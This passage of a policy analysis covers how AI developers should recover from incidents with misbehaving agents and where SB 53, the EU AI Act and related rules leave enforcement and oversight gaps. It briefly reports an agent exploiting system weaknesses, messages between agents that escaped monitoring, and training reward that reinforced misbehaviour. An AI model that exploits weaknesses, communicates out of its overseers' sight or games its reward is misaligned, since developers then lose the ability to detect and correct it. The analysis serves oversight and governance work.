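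Before training, testing or deployment resumes, the developer should rebuild the affected systems from versions it has verified and fix or report the weaknesses that the agent used. It should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls all work, and that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did. It should record the decision and the remaining risk, and senior leaders must be satisfied with that risk before work resumes.

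OpenAI had rebuilt the server and reported the flaw before it restarted its tests on 7 July, which met part of this standard. But if it had checked its monitors, it would have found that none for misaligned behaviour was running on the tests, and if it had replayed the June sessions, someone would have noticed the messages between agents before the restart.

The value of senior leaders' approval depends on what they read before giving it. The guidance lets one risk assessment cover several runs, which is sensible for routine jobs but could let a new and riskier test go ahead under an old approval. An executive can also be "satisfied" after only a brief review. The best protection against this is the written record of the remaining risk, because it shows what the executive knew and accepted.

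For incidents during training, the agencies ask that the recovery neither reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. OpenAI's practice of leaving the reward unchanged avoids making misbehaviour harder to detect, but it still reinforces the behaviour. Removing the affected episodes from the training data would avoid rewarding them, but episodes the monitors missed would remain. Returning to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared is safer if the developer also repairs the task, but it discards all the training since then.

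### What follows a breach, and what escapes

Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident, misleads the public about its compliance or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. For comparison, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review of old agent sessions, so the maximum penalty for one violation would pay for less than two days of that work. The publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

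The European penalties are heavier. A company that breaks its duties under the AI Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, but a recall has little effect on a model the developer never released.

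All of these powers depend on a regulator learning that something is wrong. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem, which is clearest in a proposed federal law that would let the government request a developer's code, training data and model weights. Officials would have to know which company to ask, but they would have no reason to ask about a model used only internally. New York partly solves this by requiring large developers to register and to renew their registration every two years. However, the register lists only the companies, not the models they run internally.

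Fixed reporting dates can also miss small changes that add up between reports. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then changes every day in February through more training, new tools and new uses. By March it may be a very different system, but if the company judges each change to be immaterial, no new disclosure is due. The Code's requirement to update a model report when a model changes materially has the same weakness, because the company decides what is material. OpenAI's framework adds a review every six months of whether an update is needed, but lists several grounds for skipping one, including a plan to release a more capable model within a month.

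A developer could detect such gradual change by comparing the system with its last assessed version instead of the previous day's, because many small changes would then appear as one large difference. The developer would need a dated record of each new tool, permission and round of training, which investigators also want.

Kwon and Casper discuss several ways to close the gaps in law. Duties could begin when a company relies on a model for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure, whatever the company calls that use. This trigger fits the risk well, but regulators would struggle to verify it. A threshold for the total computing power a model uses in operation would be easier to check, but it could cover a harmless model that does a lot of routine work and miss a dangerous one that does little. Their other options include continuous logs that regulators can inspect, access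 to the data behind the summaries, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. Inspectable logs look most promising because they would give officials evidence from routine operation as well as after an accident, though the government would need people who can interpret them.

Some of the voluntary advice may become harder to ignore even without a new law. The National Law Review predicts that the federal practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If so, a company that restarted a test without checking its monitors would have to explain why it ignored published advice.

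SB 53 offers a more direct route by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident rules if its reporting standards are equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose to follow the federal version would then violate state law by failing to meet those standards. The October practices are a poor candidate as they stand, because reporting control incidents to NIST and the NSA is optional. If a firm deadline were added, California could receive reports on the kinds of incident that its own definition leaves out.
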